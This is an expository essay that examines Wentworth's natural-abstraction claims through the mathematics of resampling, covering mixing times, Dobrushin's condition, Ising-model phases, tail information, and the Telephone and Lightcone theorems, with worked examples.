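Ascolani and colleagues rule this out for *strongly log-concave* distributions, which have a single peak and a log density that curves downwards at more than some minimum rate in every direction. They prove that the conditional terms add up to at least 1/κ* of the total divergence, where κ* is a *condition number*. It is equal to 1 if the parts are independent. If we rescale each part so that the log density curves equally sharply along every axis, κ* is large when the density has some much flatter direction that changes several parts together. A random step then reduces the KL divergence by at least a factor of

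1 − 1/(κ*n),

so it falls to 1/e of its initial value within κ*n steps. For normal distributions, the true rate is at most about twice as fast.

With 100 measurements, the stick example has 101 parts and a κ* of about 201. Its distribution is flattest in the direction where the length and all the measurements shift together. The redundancy that makes the length a candidate for an abstraction therefore also makes resampling slow to erase it. The theorem implies that information in such a system can survive exponentially long only if κ* is itself exponentially large. The theorem does not apply to the bit with its noisy copies, because that distribution has two separate peaks.

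If the parts are continuous and we pick them in random order, the mutual information between X⁰ and Xᵗ is infinite for every t. There is always some chance that we have not yet picked a particular part, and an exact copy of a real number carries infinitely many bits. Starting with one ordered sweep avoids this. For the stick, the whole state retains 3.3 bits after this sweep, and the factor of Ascolani and colleagues applies to every random step that follows.

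Newer results cover more general distributions. *Improved ℓ₀-Isoperimetry for Convex Bodies via Mass Transport* (2026) describes work by Goyal, Deligiannidis and Kantas that bounds the *conductance* of the chain for both random and fixed update orders. Conductance measures how easily probability flows out of any set of states. The noisy bit has very low conductance because half of the probability lies on each side of its barrier and hardly any crosses in one sweep.

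### Weakly dependent parts

For parts with finitely many values, Roland Dobrushin's condition guarantees that all information disappears quickly. The condition is roughly that the parts' influences on each other are small in total. The influence of part j on part i, written R_ij, is the largest change that altering j alone can make to the conditional distribution of i. This change is measured in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Trickle-down Theorems via C-Lorentzian Polynomials II* (2025) says that Dobrushin introduced the condition in 1970 for infinite systems, and later researchers noticed that it also makes resampling mix fast.

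In the argument, we run two copies of the chain from different starting states. At each step we redraw the same part in both copies, arranging the random draws so that the new values agree as often as possible.

1. Suppose the two states differ only in part j. With probability 1/n, the step picks j. Both copies then draw from the same conditional distribution and get the same value, so the difference disappears.
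2. With probability 1/n for each other part i, the step picks i instead. This creates a new difference with a probability of at most R_ij.
3. If the influences of any one part on all the others add up to at most α, and α is less than 1, the expected number of differences falls from 1 to at most 1 − (1 − α)/n.
4. If every combination of values is possible, we can connect two states that differ in many parts by changing one part at a time, and add up the bounds. After t steps, the expected number of differences is at most n·e^(−(1−α)t/n).

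This number falls below ε after n ln(n/ε)/(1 − α) steps, which is of order n log n. If the second copy starts from P, the distribution of Xᵗ is then within ε of P from every starting state. For n binary parts, the surviving information is then at most εn + h(ε) bits. With a thousand binary parts and α = 0.5, about 41,000 steps leave at most 0.001 bits in any such system.

In the example of the three weather stations, it matters how the influences are added up. Changing station 2's report moves the probability of wet at each of the other two from 0.9 to 0.1, an influence of 0.8 on each. These add up to 1.6, so the argument above fails. But stations 1 and 3 each have an influence of only 0.49 on station 2, so the total influence *on* any one station is at most 0.98. *Matrix norms and rapid mixing for spin systems* shows that mixing is fast, for both random and fixed orders, if any matrix norm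 of R is below 1. A matrix norm measures the overall size of a matrix, and the largest total influence on one part is such a norm. The modern form of the condition in *Trickle-down Theorems* uses the largest eigenvalue of R in absolute value, which is 0.88 here.

Station 2 and its neighbours are equivalent to a bit with two noisy copies. With three copies, the largest eigenvalue is already 1.39, so the condition fails. Dobrushin's theorem therefore does not apply to a system with a highly redundant bit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure does not prove that the bit lasts long, and with three copies the bit still disappears fairly quickly.

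Other versions bound the KL divergence directly. *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature* (2026) uses a theorem by Katalin Marton, which requires a particular norm of R to be below 1 and every conditional probability to be above a fixed minimum. Under these conditions, the Gibbs sampler satisfies a *log-Sobolev inequality*, which implies that the KL divergence decays exponentially.

*Factorizations of relative entropy using stochastic localization* (2025) studies samplers that redraw blocks of parts. If the parts form two groups and interact only across the groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, the sampler can redraw one whole group and then the other. Under a suitable bound on how the KL divergence splits up, it takes only on the order of log n steps. Each step redraws about half of the system, so the total is again on the order of n log n redraws.

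### Can it go faster than n log n?

The reason n log n is the best possible seems to be that picking every part at least once takes about n ln n steps when the choices are random, and until then some parts still have their original values.

Hayes and Sinclair (2007) explain in *A general lower bound for mixing of single-site dynamics on graphs* why this is not yet a proof. For n independent fair coins, the chain is already well mixed after about ½n ln n steps, when around √n coins are still untouched. The total number of heads varies by about √n anyway, so nobody can detect the untouched coins from the final state.

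Mutual information gives the same answer, provided that the observer does not know which coins we picked. With 10,000 coins, about 100 still show their original values after 46,000 steps (½n ln n). Someone with a list of the picks can read off those 100 bits, but without the list they have only about 0.7 bits of information about the starting state.

Hayes and Sinclair proved that the order of magnitude is still right when each part interacts directly with at most a fixed number of others. Any chain that makes local, reversible updates at randomly chosen parts then needs at least a constant times n log n steps to mix, even if each step updates a block of fixed size. The limit on interactions is necessary, because they also constructed systems without it that mix in a number of steps proportional to n. For models of magnets in which spins tend to align, *Mixing time for the Ising model* (2009)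 gives a lower bound of about ¼n ln n on any graph.

These lower bounds apply to the worst starting state, while mutual information averages over all starting states, so the bounds don't strictly imply that information lasts as long. The example of independent coins suggests that the two times are often similar.

Given the stick's length, the n measurements are independent of one another, so random redraws erase their individual errors after about n log n steps, or log n sweeps. The length lasts for on the order of n sweeps. With a million measurements, the errors last roughly 14 sweeps and the length on the order of a million, so after a thousand sweeps the errors are gone and the length has hardly moved. Resampling can therefore separate the two in a finite system, as long as the number of steps is neither too small nor too large. But if a system contains some quantities with ten noisy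 copies and others with a million, different stopping times preserve different sets of them.

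## What changes when the system is infinitely large?

If every combination of values is possible, resampling a finite system eventually erases all information about its starting state. Wentworth wanted a limit that keeps redundant information and loses the rest, so he let the number of parts go to infinity, which makes the mixing time go to infinity too. He argued in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that the distribution of the state still converges, but to a limit that depends on the starting state and so retains some information about it.

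Both the number of parts and the number of steps now go to infinity, and the result can depend on which limit is taken first. Wentworth knew this, but handled it "mainly by ignoring" the problem and hoping a mathematician would sort it out later.

For the stick, with n measurements, a prior of width s and noise σ, the correlation between the current length and the original one after T sweeps is

(ns² / (ns² + σ²))ᵀ,

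For any fixed n, this goes to 0 as T grows, so resampling erases the length completely. For any fixed T, it goes to 1 as n grows, so the length is fully preserved. If both grow in proportion, with T = cn, it goes to e^(−cσ²/s²), which can be anything between 0 and 1 depending on c. Wentworth's argument therefore works only if the system becomes infinite before the number of steps does.

### A magnet on a square grid

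The same effect occurs in the Ising model, where parts interact only with their neighbours. The model here is an n × n grid of N = n² spins, with opposite edges joined so that the grid has no border. A larger β in the resampling rule means a lower temperature. The critical temperature corresponds to β = ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.44.

Above the critical temperature, the mixing time is on the order of N log N steps, or log n sweeps up to a constant factor, as Gheissari and Sinclair (2021) recount in *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations*. *Cutoff for the Ising model on the lattice* (2009) proves that the chain stays far from mixed until the number of sweeps reaches a particular multiple of log n, then mixes almost at once.

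Lubetzky and Sly (2010) proved in *Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time* that the mixing time at the critical temperature is at most a fixed power of n. The most persistent correlation lasts for at least about n^(7/4) sweeps, and simulations suggest about n^2.17.

Below the critical temperature, the mixing time grows exponentially with the side length n. Lubetzky and Sly credit Schonmann with first proving this, in 1987, for very low temperatures. Chayes, Chayes and Schonmann then extended the result to every temperature below the critical one.

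The total magnetisation M, the sum of all the spins, explains much of this pattern. N redraws change M by about n at most, because the individual changes partly cancel. Above the critical temperature, M is typically about n in size, so it can lose its original value within a few sweeps. At the critical temperature, distant spins are noticeably correlated and M is typically about n^(15/8) in size. A random walk with steps of size n needs about (n^(15/8)/n)² = n^(7/4) sweeps to cover that range, which gives the lower bound.

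Below the critical temperature, M is on the order of n² and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A free random walk would cover this range in about n² sweeps, but the chain takes longer because the states in the middle are improbable. Each step changes M by at most 2, so to change sign the chain has to pass through states where M is close to zero. At low temperatures, such a state typically consists of a mostly plus region and a mostly minus region, separated by a boundary at least about n long. Each pair of neighbours that disagree across this boundary multiplies the state's probability by e^(−2β).

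The many possible shapes of a boundary partly offset this penalty. But a line of length ℓ has at most about 3^ℓ possible shapes from a given starting point, so the penalty outweighs the number of shapes if e^(2β) > 3, or β > 0.55. Rudolf Peierls used this kind of count in 1936 to show that the model has a critical temperature. More exact methods show that the barrier exists up to the critical temperature.

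So the sign of M lasts for a number of steps exponential in n, because nearly every part of the grid carries a noisy record of it. The bit with N independent noisy copies lasts longer, for a time exponential in N. With a million spins, the exponent for the sign of M is proportional to the side length of 1,000, because changing the sign only requires an improbable boundary rather than half a million separate errors.

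#### Is the sign the only thing that lasts?

Gheissari and Sinclair tested this by starting the chain with all spins plus or all spins minus, each with probability one half, so the sign begins with its correct distribution. They proved that this removes the exponential delay, and the chain mixes in N^(1+o(1)) steps, where the exponent approaches 1 as the grid grows.

The proof covers only these two uniform starts, but a short argument extends it to typical ones. Suppose we run one copy of the chain from the all-plus state and another from a random state with positive M, using the same random numbers for both. Because neighbours tend to agree, the first copy has a plus wherever the second one does. Once both copies have nearly the same average magnetisation, they can differ at very few sites, and Gheissari and Sinclair's error bound is small enough that they very probably agree everywhere.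 By then the second copy retains nothing of its starting state except the sign of M. In a large grid, the surviving information is therefore very close to one bit from slightly more than N steps to exponentially many.

Mixing takes longer from some unusual starting states. A wide strip of minus spins across a mostly plus grid slows mixing by at least a power of n, and Gheissari and Sinclair expect the delay to be exponential in three dimensions. But such strips are exponentially improbable under P, so they add very little to the mutual information. Other network shapes may have further obstacles. *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs* (2025) notes that in sparse random networks, states with M near zero can trap the chain at zero temperature.

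### One resampling rule, several distributions

The usual formula for P does not work on an infinite grid because the total energy there is generally infinite. Statistical mechanics starts from the conditional distributions instead. A *Gibbs measure* is a distribution over infinite states that gives every finite set of spins the correct conditional distribution given all the others. Stroock (1978), in *Lectures on Infinite Interacting Systems*, points out that checking this one spin at a time is enough. A Gibbs measure is therefore any distribution that agrees with the resampling rule at every site.

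On a finite grid, only one distribution agrees with the rule. On the infinite square grid, this is still true at and above the critical temperature, but not below it. *Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (2007) explains how to construct two such distributions below the critical temperature. We surround a finite grid with plus spins and move this border out to infinity, which gives a distribution μ⁺ with mostly plus spins. A border of minus spins gives its mirror image, μ⁻. Every other Gibbs measure on this grid is a mixture of the two, so a state drawn from it comes from μ⁺ with some probability α and from μ⁻ otherwise. If we instead grow a grid with no border, the limit is the mixture with α = ½.

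A *pure phase* is a Gibbs measure that is not a mixture of other Gibbs measures. Some models have more than two pure phases. For three-dimensional systems at very low temperatures, *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures* (Friedli and Velenik, 2017) describes Gibbs measures in which nearly all spins on one side of a plane are plus and nearly all on the other side are minus.

*Tail information* distinguishes the pure phases. It is whatever we can still compute after discarding any finite set of parts. The average spin over the whole infinite grid is tail information because no finite set of spins affects it. The value of a particular spin is tail information only if the other spins determine it.

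Friedli and Velenik prove that a Gibbs measure is a pure phase if and only if it gives every tail event a probability of 0 or 1. In a pure phase, large-scale quantities such as the average spin therefore have definite values, and distant regions are nearly independent. By the general decomposition theorem, every Gibbs measure is a mixture of pure phases in exactly one way. With probability 1, the tail information in a state determines which phase the state came from.

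### What infinite resampling conserves

We cannot pick a part uniformly at random from infinitely many. The usual solution is to give each part its own clock, which rings at random times, once per unit of time on average. When a part's clock rings, we resample that part, so one unit of time corresponds roughly to one sweep.

Stroock proved what this process conserves, under the following conditions:

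- The parts are ±1 spins on a grid of any dimension, and every spin can flip at any time with a positive rate.
- The rates depend continuously on the state, which means that sufficiently distant spins make almost no difference to them.
- The rates define a unique process, and versions that update only a finite region approximate it.
- The starting distribution is *reversible*, so that a recording of the process looks statistically the same when played backwards.

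The Ising model with resampling meets these conditions if the starting state comes from a Gibbs measure. A finite-variance function of the state then keeps its value forever if and only if it depends only on the tail information, apart from events of probability zero. Stroock also showed that for any finite-variance function φ, the expected value of φ at time t given the starting state converges to its expected value given only the tail information.

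Reversibility is the main tool in the proof. Yagisita (2023), in *In Markov process, an extremal reversible measure is an extremal invariant measure*, gives a short version for chains that move in discrete steps. Let Tf(x) be the expected value of f one step after the state x. For a reversible chain,

E[f(X⁰)(f(X⁰) − Tf(X⁰))] = ½ E[(f(X⁰) − f(X¹))²].

If f stays the same on average, so that Tf = f, the left side is zero. The right side is an average of squares, so it can be zero only if resampling leaves the value of f unchanged, f(X⁰) = f(X¹), with probability 1.

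Stroock's continuous-time formula has a similar sum of squares, with one term for each site. If the sum is zero and all the rates are positive, flipping any single spin leaves f unchanged. Repeated flips can therefore change any finite set of spins without changing f, so f depends only on tail information. The converse is less obvious because the clocks redraw infinitely many spins in any time interval, however short. Proving it relies on the condition that finite regions approximate the whole process. *Irreducible recurrence, ergodicity, and extremality of invariant measures for resolvents* (2014) establishes a related link between pure phases and conserved functions for parts with real-number values.

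The theorem is an infinite version of the component theorem. A finite Ising grid has one component, but an infinite grid has infinitely many, because no finite series of single-spin changes connects two states that differ at infinitely many sites, such as all-plus and all-minus. Most of the differences between these components do not count as information. For example, every tail event for infinitely many independent coins has probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law, so nothing about the starting state survives in the limit.

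Wentworth's theorem assumes that a summary F(X⁰) of the starting state determines the distribution of the state after infinitely many steps. For systems that meet Stroock's conditions, the tail information is such a summary. The state after infinitely many steps is in effect a fresh draw from the pure phase that the starting state belonged to. For these systems, the mathematics that Wentworth hoped someone would supply has existed since the 1970s, but it doesn't show how large the summary is.

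The theorem also gives no rate at which the other details disappear. Fisher and Huse predicted that in the plus phase, the memory of an all-plus start fades roughly as e^(−c√t). A heuristic reason is that a droplet of minus spins with radius R has probability about e^(−cR) and takes time of order R² to shrink away, so the droplets that matter at time t have radius about √t. Gheissari and Sinclair proved weaker bounds that hold at every temperature below the critical one.

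### Endless rolls of a die

Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias infinitely many times, and each roll is one part of the system. The sequence of rolls is *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any of them does not change the joint distribution. De Finetti's theorem says that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent, identically distributed variables. For the die, each set of face probabilities defines one such sequence, and the mixture reflects our uncertainty about which set is correct.

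The tail information here is the bias. The long-run frequency of each face equals its probability, and removing any finite number of rolls doesn't change these frequencies. *Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem* uses this to construct the bias, defining the probability of a face as its conditional probability given the tail. Roy and Schrittesser (2023) note that one can equally condition on whatever stays the same when finitely many rolls are reordered.

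If we discard one roll, the rest still determine the bias exactly, so we draw the new roll from the correct face probabilities, and it is otherwise independent of the old one. Resampling therefore preserves the bias forever but erases each individual result the first time we redraw it. Stroock's conditions do not cover this example, because the distribution of a roll depends on the whole infinite sequence rather than mainly on nearby rolls, but the direct argument doesn't need his theorem.

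A finite number N of rolls determines the bias only approximately. If all possible biases are equally likely beforehand, each random resampling step reduces the expected difference between the number of sixes and N/6 by a factor of

1 − 6/(N(N + 5)).

With 1,000 rolls, the difference falls to 1/e after about 167,500 steps, which is about the same number of redraws as 168 sweeps. With a million rolls, it takes about 167,000 sweeps.

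De Finetti's theorem is also only approximate for finite sequences. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *De Finetti theorem* bounds the error for m variables out of N. If we know the overall tally of results from N rolls, treating m of the rolls as independent changes the probability of any particular set of results for them by at most m²/N. For 10 rolls out of 10,000, the error is at most 0.01.

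### Can the surviving information be infinite?

Leon Lang, a co-author of the 2023 review, objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that if the system is infinite from the start, the mutual information between the first and last states will probably often be infinite. In that case, there is no reason to expect a small summary. He added that Wentworth had not shown that a low-dimensional summary exists in any realistic setting.

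Mutual information can be infinite even if nothing survives in the limit. In a system of infinitely many independent coins, each with its own clock, a coin still shares about 1.5 billionths of a bit with its original value after ten units of time, because there is a small chance that its clock has not rung. The total over all the coins is infinite, and it remains infinite at every later time.

We can avoid this by looking at a finite window A of the later state and asking how much information it contains about the entire starting state. Under Stroock's conditions, the conditional distribution of the spins in A converges to their distribution given the tail information, so

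I(X⁰; X_Aᵗ) → I(tail; X_A) as t → ∞.

The information that a window of spins retains about the original state cannot exceed one bit per spin. For the coins, the limit is zero. For an Ising model with β = 0.5 that is equally likely to be in either phase, the average spin in the plus phase is 0.911, so a single spin retains 0.74 bits forever. As the window grows, the total approaches one bit, the entropy of the sign. Surviving information in an infinite system can thus be defined exactly by taking three limits to infinity in order: system size, time, and window size.

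With this definition, the surviving information is finite if the tail information amounts to a choice among finitely many phases. It is infinite if the tail information includes a continuous quantity, such as the bias of the die or the length of the stick, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The summary can still be small, since the die's bias consists of five independent numbers and the stick's length is one number. In finite systems, the number of bits grows slowly with the number of measurements. If the prior is as wide as the noise, the stick's length retains 7.8 bits after ten sweeps with a million measurements, and 17.8 bits with a trillion.

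Lang's objection is more serious if there are infinitely many independent quantities, each with infinitely many copies. If we replace the single die with infinitely many dice, each with its own bias and an endless sequence of rolls, resampling preserves every bias, so no finite list of numbers can summarise what survives. Something similar can happen in magnets on branching trees. At low enough temperatures, the endless branches beyond any site carry noisy information about its spin, and there are infinitely many such sites. *A-localized states for clock models on trees and their extremal decomposition* (2024) studies spins on trees that point in one of several directions, like the hand of a clock, and how their Gibbs measures split into pure phases that it calls "glassy".

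An infinite universe could also preserve too little information. A gear has a finite number of patches, so if only those patches record its rotation speed, the speed is not tail information. Under conditions like Stroock's, resampling would eventually erase it, no matter how many other objects there were. The speed would survive forever only if the number of patches in the gear itself went to infinity. Wentworth's limit therefore depends on which parts of the system we imagine growing.

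## Does the surviving information account for all long-range dependence?

Wentworth's interest in infinite systems came from his claim that resampling conserves any information one patch of a large gear contains about another patch far away. Once we know the rotation speed, we can't learn anything about the jostling of the atoms in one patch from the jostling in the other. If this is right, the information that many parts encode is also the information that matters far away, so these two ideas about abstraction agree.

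To state the claim exactly, let F(X) be a summary of the state that fixes every quantity resampling conserves. Let B₁, B₂, … be an endless sequence of Markov blankets, each enclosing the one before and sharing no parts with it. The claim in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is that

I(B₁; B_n | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞.

The left side is the average amount of information that B_n gives about B₁ once F(X) is known. Wentworth's proof combines a theorem about nested blankets with a theorem about the interaction graph.

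### The Telephone Theorem

The first theorem is older than the resampling idea. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compared the physical world to the game in which people whisper a message along a line. The temperature of a toaster, for example, can affect a distant thermometer only through successive layers of air. Call the toaster M₀ and the layers M₁, M₂ and so on. Each layer is a Markov blanket, so M₀ can influence M_{n+1} only through M_n. The argument is short:

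1. By the data processing inequality, I(M₀; M_n) cannot rise as n grows.
2. It cannot fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite it approaches some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing.

In the long run, then, information is either kept almost perfectly from layer to layer or lost altogether.

Wentworth also worked out what perfect conservation requires. Let f_n(M_n) be the distribution of M₀ given M_n. If M_{n+1} contains exactly as much information about M₀ as M_n does, then f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability 1. This equation is a deterministic constraint between the two layers, and the value they share contains all the information that either layer has about M₀.

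Extending the earlier pair of thermometers into a long line shows both outcomes. The pair's readings sometimes differed but were always in the same half of the scale. In the line, the first thermometer shares 1.53 bits with the second, 1.008 bits with the eleventh, and barely more than one bit with any thermometer much further along. The one bit that remains is which half of the scale the readings are in, because that is the same all along the line, while information about the exact reading fades with distance.

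The layers can also be successive moments in time. Wentworth's example is a sealed box of gas, where chaotic collisions soon make the molecules' early positions useless for prediction. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, and these are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

#### Constraints that hold only in the limit

The theorem does not imply that any two layers agree exactly. Wentworth called this "the big loophole" and illustrated it with an example about string. Someone cuts two strings to match an original, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two more to match each of those, and so on, so layer n has 2ⁿ strings.

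No string is an exact copy of an earlier one. But the average length in layer n equals the original length plus an error with variance σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ². If the original length has a normal prior with the same variance as the cutting error, layer 1 contains 0.79 bits about it, layer 2 contains 0.61, and the amount approaches 0.5 in later layers. The average carries this information. Successive averages get closer together, although the probability that any two are exactly equal is zero.

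Chan, Lang and Jenner made the theorem precise in *Natural Abstractions*. For any Markov chain whose variables are discrete or have densities, there are functions f_n such that f_n(M_n) contains all that M_n reveals about M₀ and converges in probability to a limit f_∞. Their proof starts from the fact that the information about M₀ lost between layers n and n + k equals I(M₀; M_n | M_{n+k}). When this loss is small, M_n adds little to a prediction of M₀ from M_{n+k}, so the two layers give nearly the same prediction.

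Lévy's downward theorem, a standard result in probability theory, gives the same conclusion more directly. Because each layer is a blanket, predicting M₀ from M_n is the same as predicting it from M_n and all the layers beyond it. As n grows, we predict from less and less information, so by the theorem the predictions converge with probability 1. The limit is the prediction from whatever we can still compute after discarding any finite number of layers, so f_∞ is a kind of tail information.

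The theorem is weaker than it may sound. A commenter on Wentworth's post described the mathematics as close to a tautology: one can predict M₀ by keeping its conditional distribution, and at some point the uncertainty stops growing. The function f_n is that distribution, and the theorem does not guarantee that it reduces to a simple quantity such as a temperature. It need not be small either, since everything survives if every layer is a perfect copy of the one before. The summary may also depend on which blankets we choose. Resampling was meant to remove this defect by providing one summary that works for every sequence of blankets.

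### Does resampling preserve the interaction graph?

In the second theorem, Wentworth argued that if P *factors over a graph*, so does P[X^∞ | X⁰], the distribution of the resampled state given the starting state. A distribution factors over a graph if it is a product of terms, each involving only parts that all interact directly with one another. Any set of parts that separates the graph into two pieces is then a Markov blanket. In the gear, this would mean that once we know the rotation speed, the remaining details still interact only with their immediate surroundings.

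His proof sketch uses three facts:

1. After enough steps, the distribution of the state given X⁰ stops changing, so another redraw leaves it as it is.
2. The new value of part i depends only on the neighbours of part i.
3. Given the current state, X⁰ has no further effect on the next redraw.

The final value of part i is therefore independent of all the other parts, given X⁰ and the neighbours of part i. By the *Hammersley–Clifford theorem*, a distribution with this property for every part factors over the graph.

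Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth later considered the proof incorrect. At least one step, the last, fails because it relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to have a probability above zero. In a finite system, resampling conserves information only if some combinations are impossible, so the theorem doesn't apply when there is any conserved information to condition on.

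#### A ring of six coloured sites

The conclusion can fail, not just the proof. Suppose six sites in a ring are each red, green or blue, no two neighbours have the same colour, and all 66 such colourings are equally likely. This distribution factors over the ring because the rule involves only pairs of neighbours.

A redraw can change a site only if its two neighbours have the same colour. In six of the colourings, such as red-green-blue-red-green-blue, no site has matching neighbours, so resampling never changes them. The other 60 colourings form a single component.

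Suppose that sites 1 and 4 are both red. They separate sites 2 and 3 from sites 5 and 6, so the two pairs are independent under P. Each pair is either green-blue or blue-green, with equal probability. If both pairs are in the same order, the colouring is one of the six that never change. So if the chain started in the large component, the pairs must be in opposite orders, and sites 2 and 3 determine sites 5 and 6. Conditioning on what resampling conserves therefore creates one bit of dependence between the pairs, even when the blanket, sites 1 and 4, is fixed.

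Longer rings have the same problem. We can go around the ring, adding 1 for each step from red to green, green to blue or blue to red, and subtracting 1 for each step the other way. Resampling never changes the total. If we know the total is zero, the count for one half of the ring determines the count for the other half. In a ring of 600 sites, the two halves then share about three bits of information even after we know the colours of the two sites that separate them.

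The total has all-but-one redundancy, since we can recover the colour count after losing any one site. But we cannot always recover it after losing two neighbouring sites, as the ring of six shows. This is why the graph does not separate the two arcs.

Tail information does not have this weakness, because the parts of an infinite system outside any finite region already determine it. Once we know those parts, learning the tail information cannot change our prediction for the region, which still depends only on the region's immediate neighbours. Under Stroock's conditions, the surviving information is the tail information, so Wentworth's conclusion holds for every finite region in those systems.

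### Joining the two theorems

Wentworth finished his proof by applying the Telephone Theorem to the resampled state. By that theorem, information can reach distant layers only through a constraint f_n(B_n) = f_{n+1}(B_{n+1}). When part of one layer is redrawn, the other layer still fixes the shared value, so the new part must be consistent with it. Resampling therefore conserves the value, and F determines it. F thus accounts for all the information that reaches distant layers.

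Chan, Lang and Jenner expressed the same idea using the limit f_∞. A redraw changes at most one part, which belongs to at most one layer. The layers further out stay the same, and f_∞ depends only on layers arbitrarily far out, so the redraw cannot change it. They presented this as a sketch and said they could not be sure the claim was provable.

The argument has two gaps. It needs exact equalities between layers, but the Telephone Theorem provides only approximate ones, and small mismatches can build up over many redraws. The version with f_∞ avoids this problem for any finite number of redraws, but an infinite system undergoes infinitely many in any interval of time. Both versions also take F as given.

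#### A direct proof for infinite systems

For many infinite systems, using the tail information as F fills these gaps. Suppose B₁ has finitely many possible values, each blanket encloses finitely many parts, and every part eventually lies inside some blanket.

1. The parts from B_n outwards determine the tail information, because only finitely many parts are missing.
2. Since B_n is a Markov blanket, nothing further out adds to what B_n reveals about B₁. Knowing the tail information as well as B_n is therefore no help.
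3. The information that B_n provides about B₁ is then the sum of what the tail provides and what B_n adds to it. In symbols, I(B₁; B_n | tail) = I(B₁; B_n) − I(B₁; tail).
4. As n grows, the prediction of B₁ from B_n converges to the prediction from the tail information, as in the Telephone Theorem. The right side therefore tends to zero.

Wentworth's main claim is therefore true for systems that satisfy Stroock's conditions. The same summary works for every sequence of blankets of this kind.

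In the infinite Ising grid at β = 0.5, for example, two very distant spins agree 91.5% of the time and share 0.58 bits of information when both phases are equally likely. If we know which phase the grid is in, the information they share falls to zero as the distance grows.

The proof does not determine how large the tail information is. In the example of the strings, the average length in distant layers converges to a limit, and the average length of each individual string's descendants converges to its own limit. Removing finitely many strings changes none of these limits, so F has to contain infinitely many numbers, although only one of them is needed for the layers around the original string.

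Wentworth had hoped for a much simpler description. *Natural Abstractions* gives a nearly complete proof of another of his results, a generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if a sparsely connected system has a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system has parts, most of its distribution belongs to an *exponential family*. The logarithm of the probability is then essentially a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, so the distribution is convenient to store and calculate with.

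Applying this to resampling requires knowing that F is low-dimensional and that the resampled system keeps a sparse graph. No one has proved the first, and the argument for the second relied on the faulty factorisation theorem. Wentworth told the three reviewers he thought there was an 80% chance that the hoped-for conclusion was false.

### The Lightcone Theorem

These arguments assume an infinite gear, and Wentworth found that simply adding error terms to them gave rather weak results for finite gears. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he replaced the infinite limit with an exact statement about a finite number of redraws.

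The process now runs in *rounds*. Each round redraws a set of parts, no two of which are neighbours, in an order fixed in advance. On a line of parts, one round can redraw the odd-numbered parts and the next the even-numbered ones, so two rounds make a sweep. The distance between two parts is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In a belief network, two variables that influence the same third variable also count as neighbours.

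Given X⁰, groups of parts in X^T that are at least 2T apart are exactly independent. This theorem holds for every T and for systems of any size.

The name comes from physics, where the light cone of an event contains everything that it can affect without a signal travelling faster than light. Here, news travels at most one link per round:

1. A redraw uses the current values of the neighbours and a fresh random number.
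2. The value of part i after the last round can therefore depend on a random number used at part i in that round, on one used up to one link away in the round before, and so on. In the first round, the random number can have been used up to T − 1 links away.
3. If we know X⁰, these random numbers are the only remaining source of uncertainty.
4. Two parts can have a random number in common only if some third part is within T − 1 links of both, so they can be at most 2T − 2 links apart. Groups that are further apart depend on separate random numbers and are independent.

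The count shows that a distance of 2T − 1 is already enough. It also doesn't assume that all combinations of values are possible, so it applies to the ring of colours.

Wentworth's own proof uses an altered process that never redraws the parts at distance exactly T from some region. Those parts keep their starting values and separate the region from everything beyond them, so the two sides are independent given X⁰. The effects of the alteration spread by one link per round, and after T rounds they have not reached the region or anything at least 2T away from it. The region and those distant parts must therefore also be independent given X⁰ in the original process. A commenter proposed the shorter argument about overlapping cones, and Wentworth replied that it probably worked.

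The independence holds for any starting distribution, but X^T follows P only if X⁰ is drawn from P. In that case, we can write P as an average, over starting states, of distributions in which distant parts are independent.

#### A chain of spins

We can extend the three weather stations into a long line, with +1 for wet and −1 for dry. Stations d links apart then have a correlation of 0.8ᵈ. When a station is redrawn, its expected value is 0.488 times the sum of its two neighbours' values.

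After the first round, which redraws the odd stations, all the stations are independent given X⁰, because the even ones have not changed and each odd one was redrawn with its own random number.

The second round redraws the even stations. Stations 2 and 4 both use the new value of station 3, so they are no longer independent given X⁰. Their covariance given X⁰ is only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.64 when X⁰ is unknown. Stations 2 and 5 are three links apart and depend on no shared redrawn value, so their covariance is exactly zero given X⁰, compared with 0.51 when X⁰ is unknown.

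The dependence usually becomes tiny at distances well short of where it reaches zero. After ten rounds, stations 18 links apart can still share one random number, but their covariance given X⁰ is at most 0.0000025. Another commenter noted that physicists find a similar pattern in large quantum systems, where disturbances generally travel more slowly than the maximum speed and leave a region of very weak correlation near the edge of the cone.

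### Is the starting state a useful summary?

X⁰ explains the long-range dependence in X^T, but it is as large as the system. A commenter objected that the theorem only lets us ignore information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that a smaller summary should be able to replace X⁰, because resampling wipes out most of X⁰'s details and the summary can omit them.

He therefore defined Λ as the distribution of X^T given X⁰. This is the smallest exact summary, since it distinguishes two starting states only if they lead to different probabilities for X^T. Distant parts are still independent given Λ. But as he acknowledged, a much smaller summary might be nearly as good, and Λ may not be an efficient way to store the information.

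The line of stations shows that an exact summary can still retain much of the original data. The first round redraws the odd stations from the even ones, so the original odd values have no further influence. In a line that closes into a ring or continues forever, any two patterns of even stations lead to different expected values after any number of rounds, except for the two patterns that strictly alternate wet and dry, which lead to the same ones. Λ therefore retains essentially every original even value, however long the process runs. After 200 rounds, X⁰ shifts the expected value of any station by less than 0.01, but Λ still records these shifts exactly.

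A rougher summary could ignore them. By that time, however, the theorem guarantees independence only for stations at least 399 links apart, whose original correlation was about 10⁻³⁹. For this chain, a strong guarantee therefore requires a huge summary, and the guarantee available with a small summary adds almost nothing.

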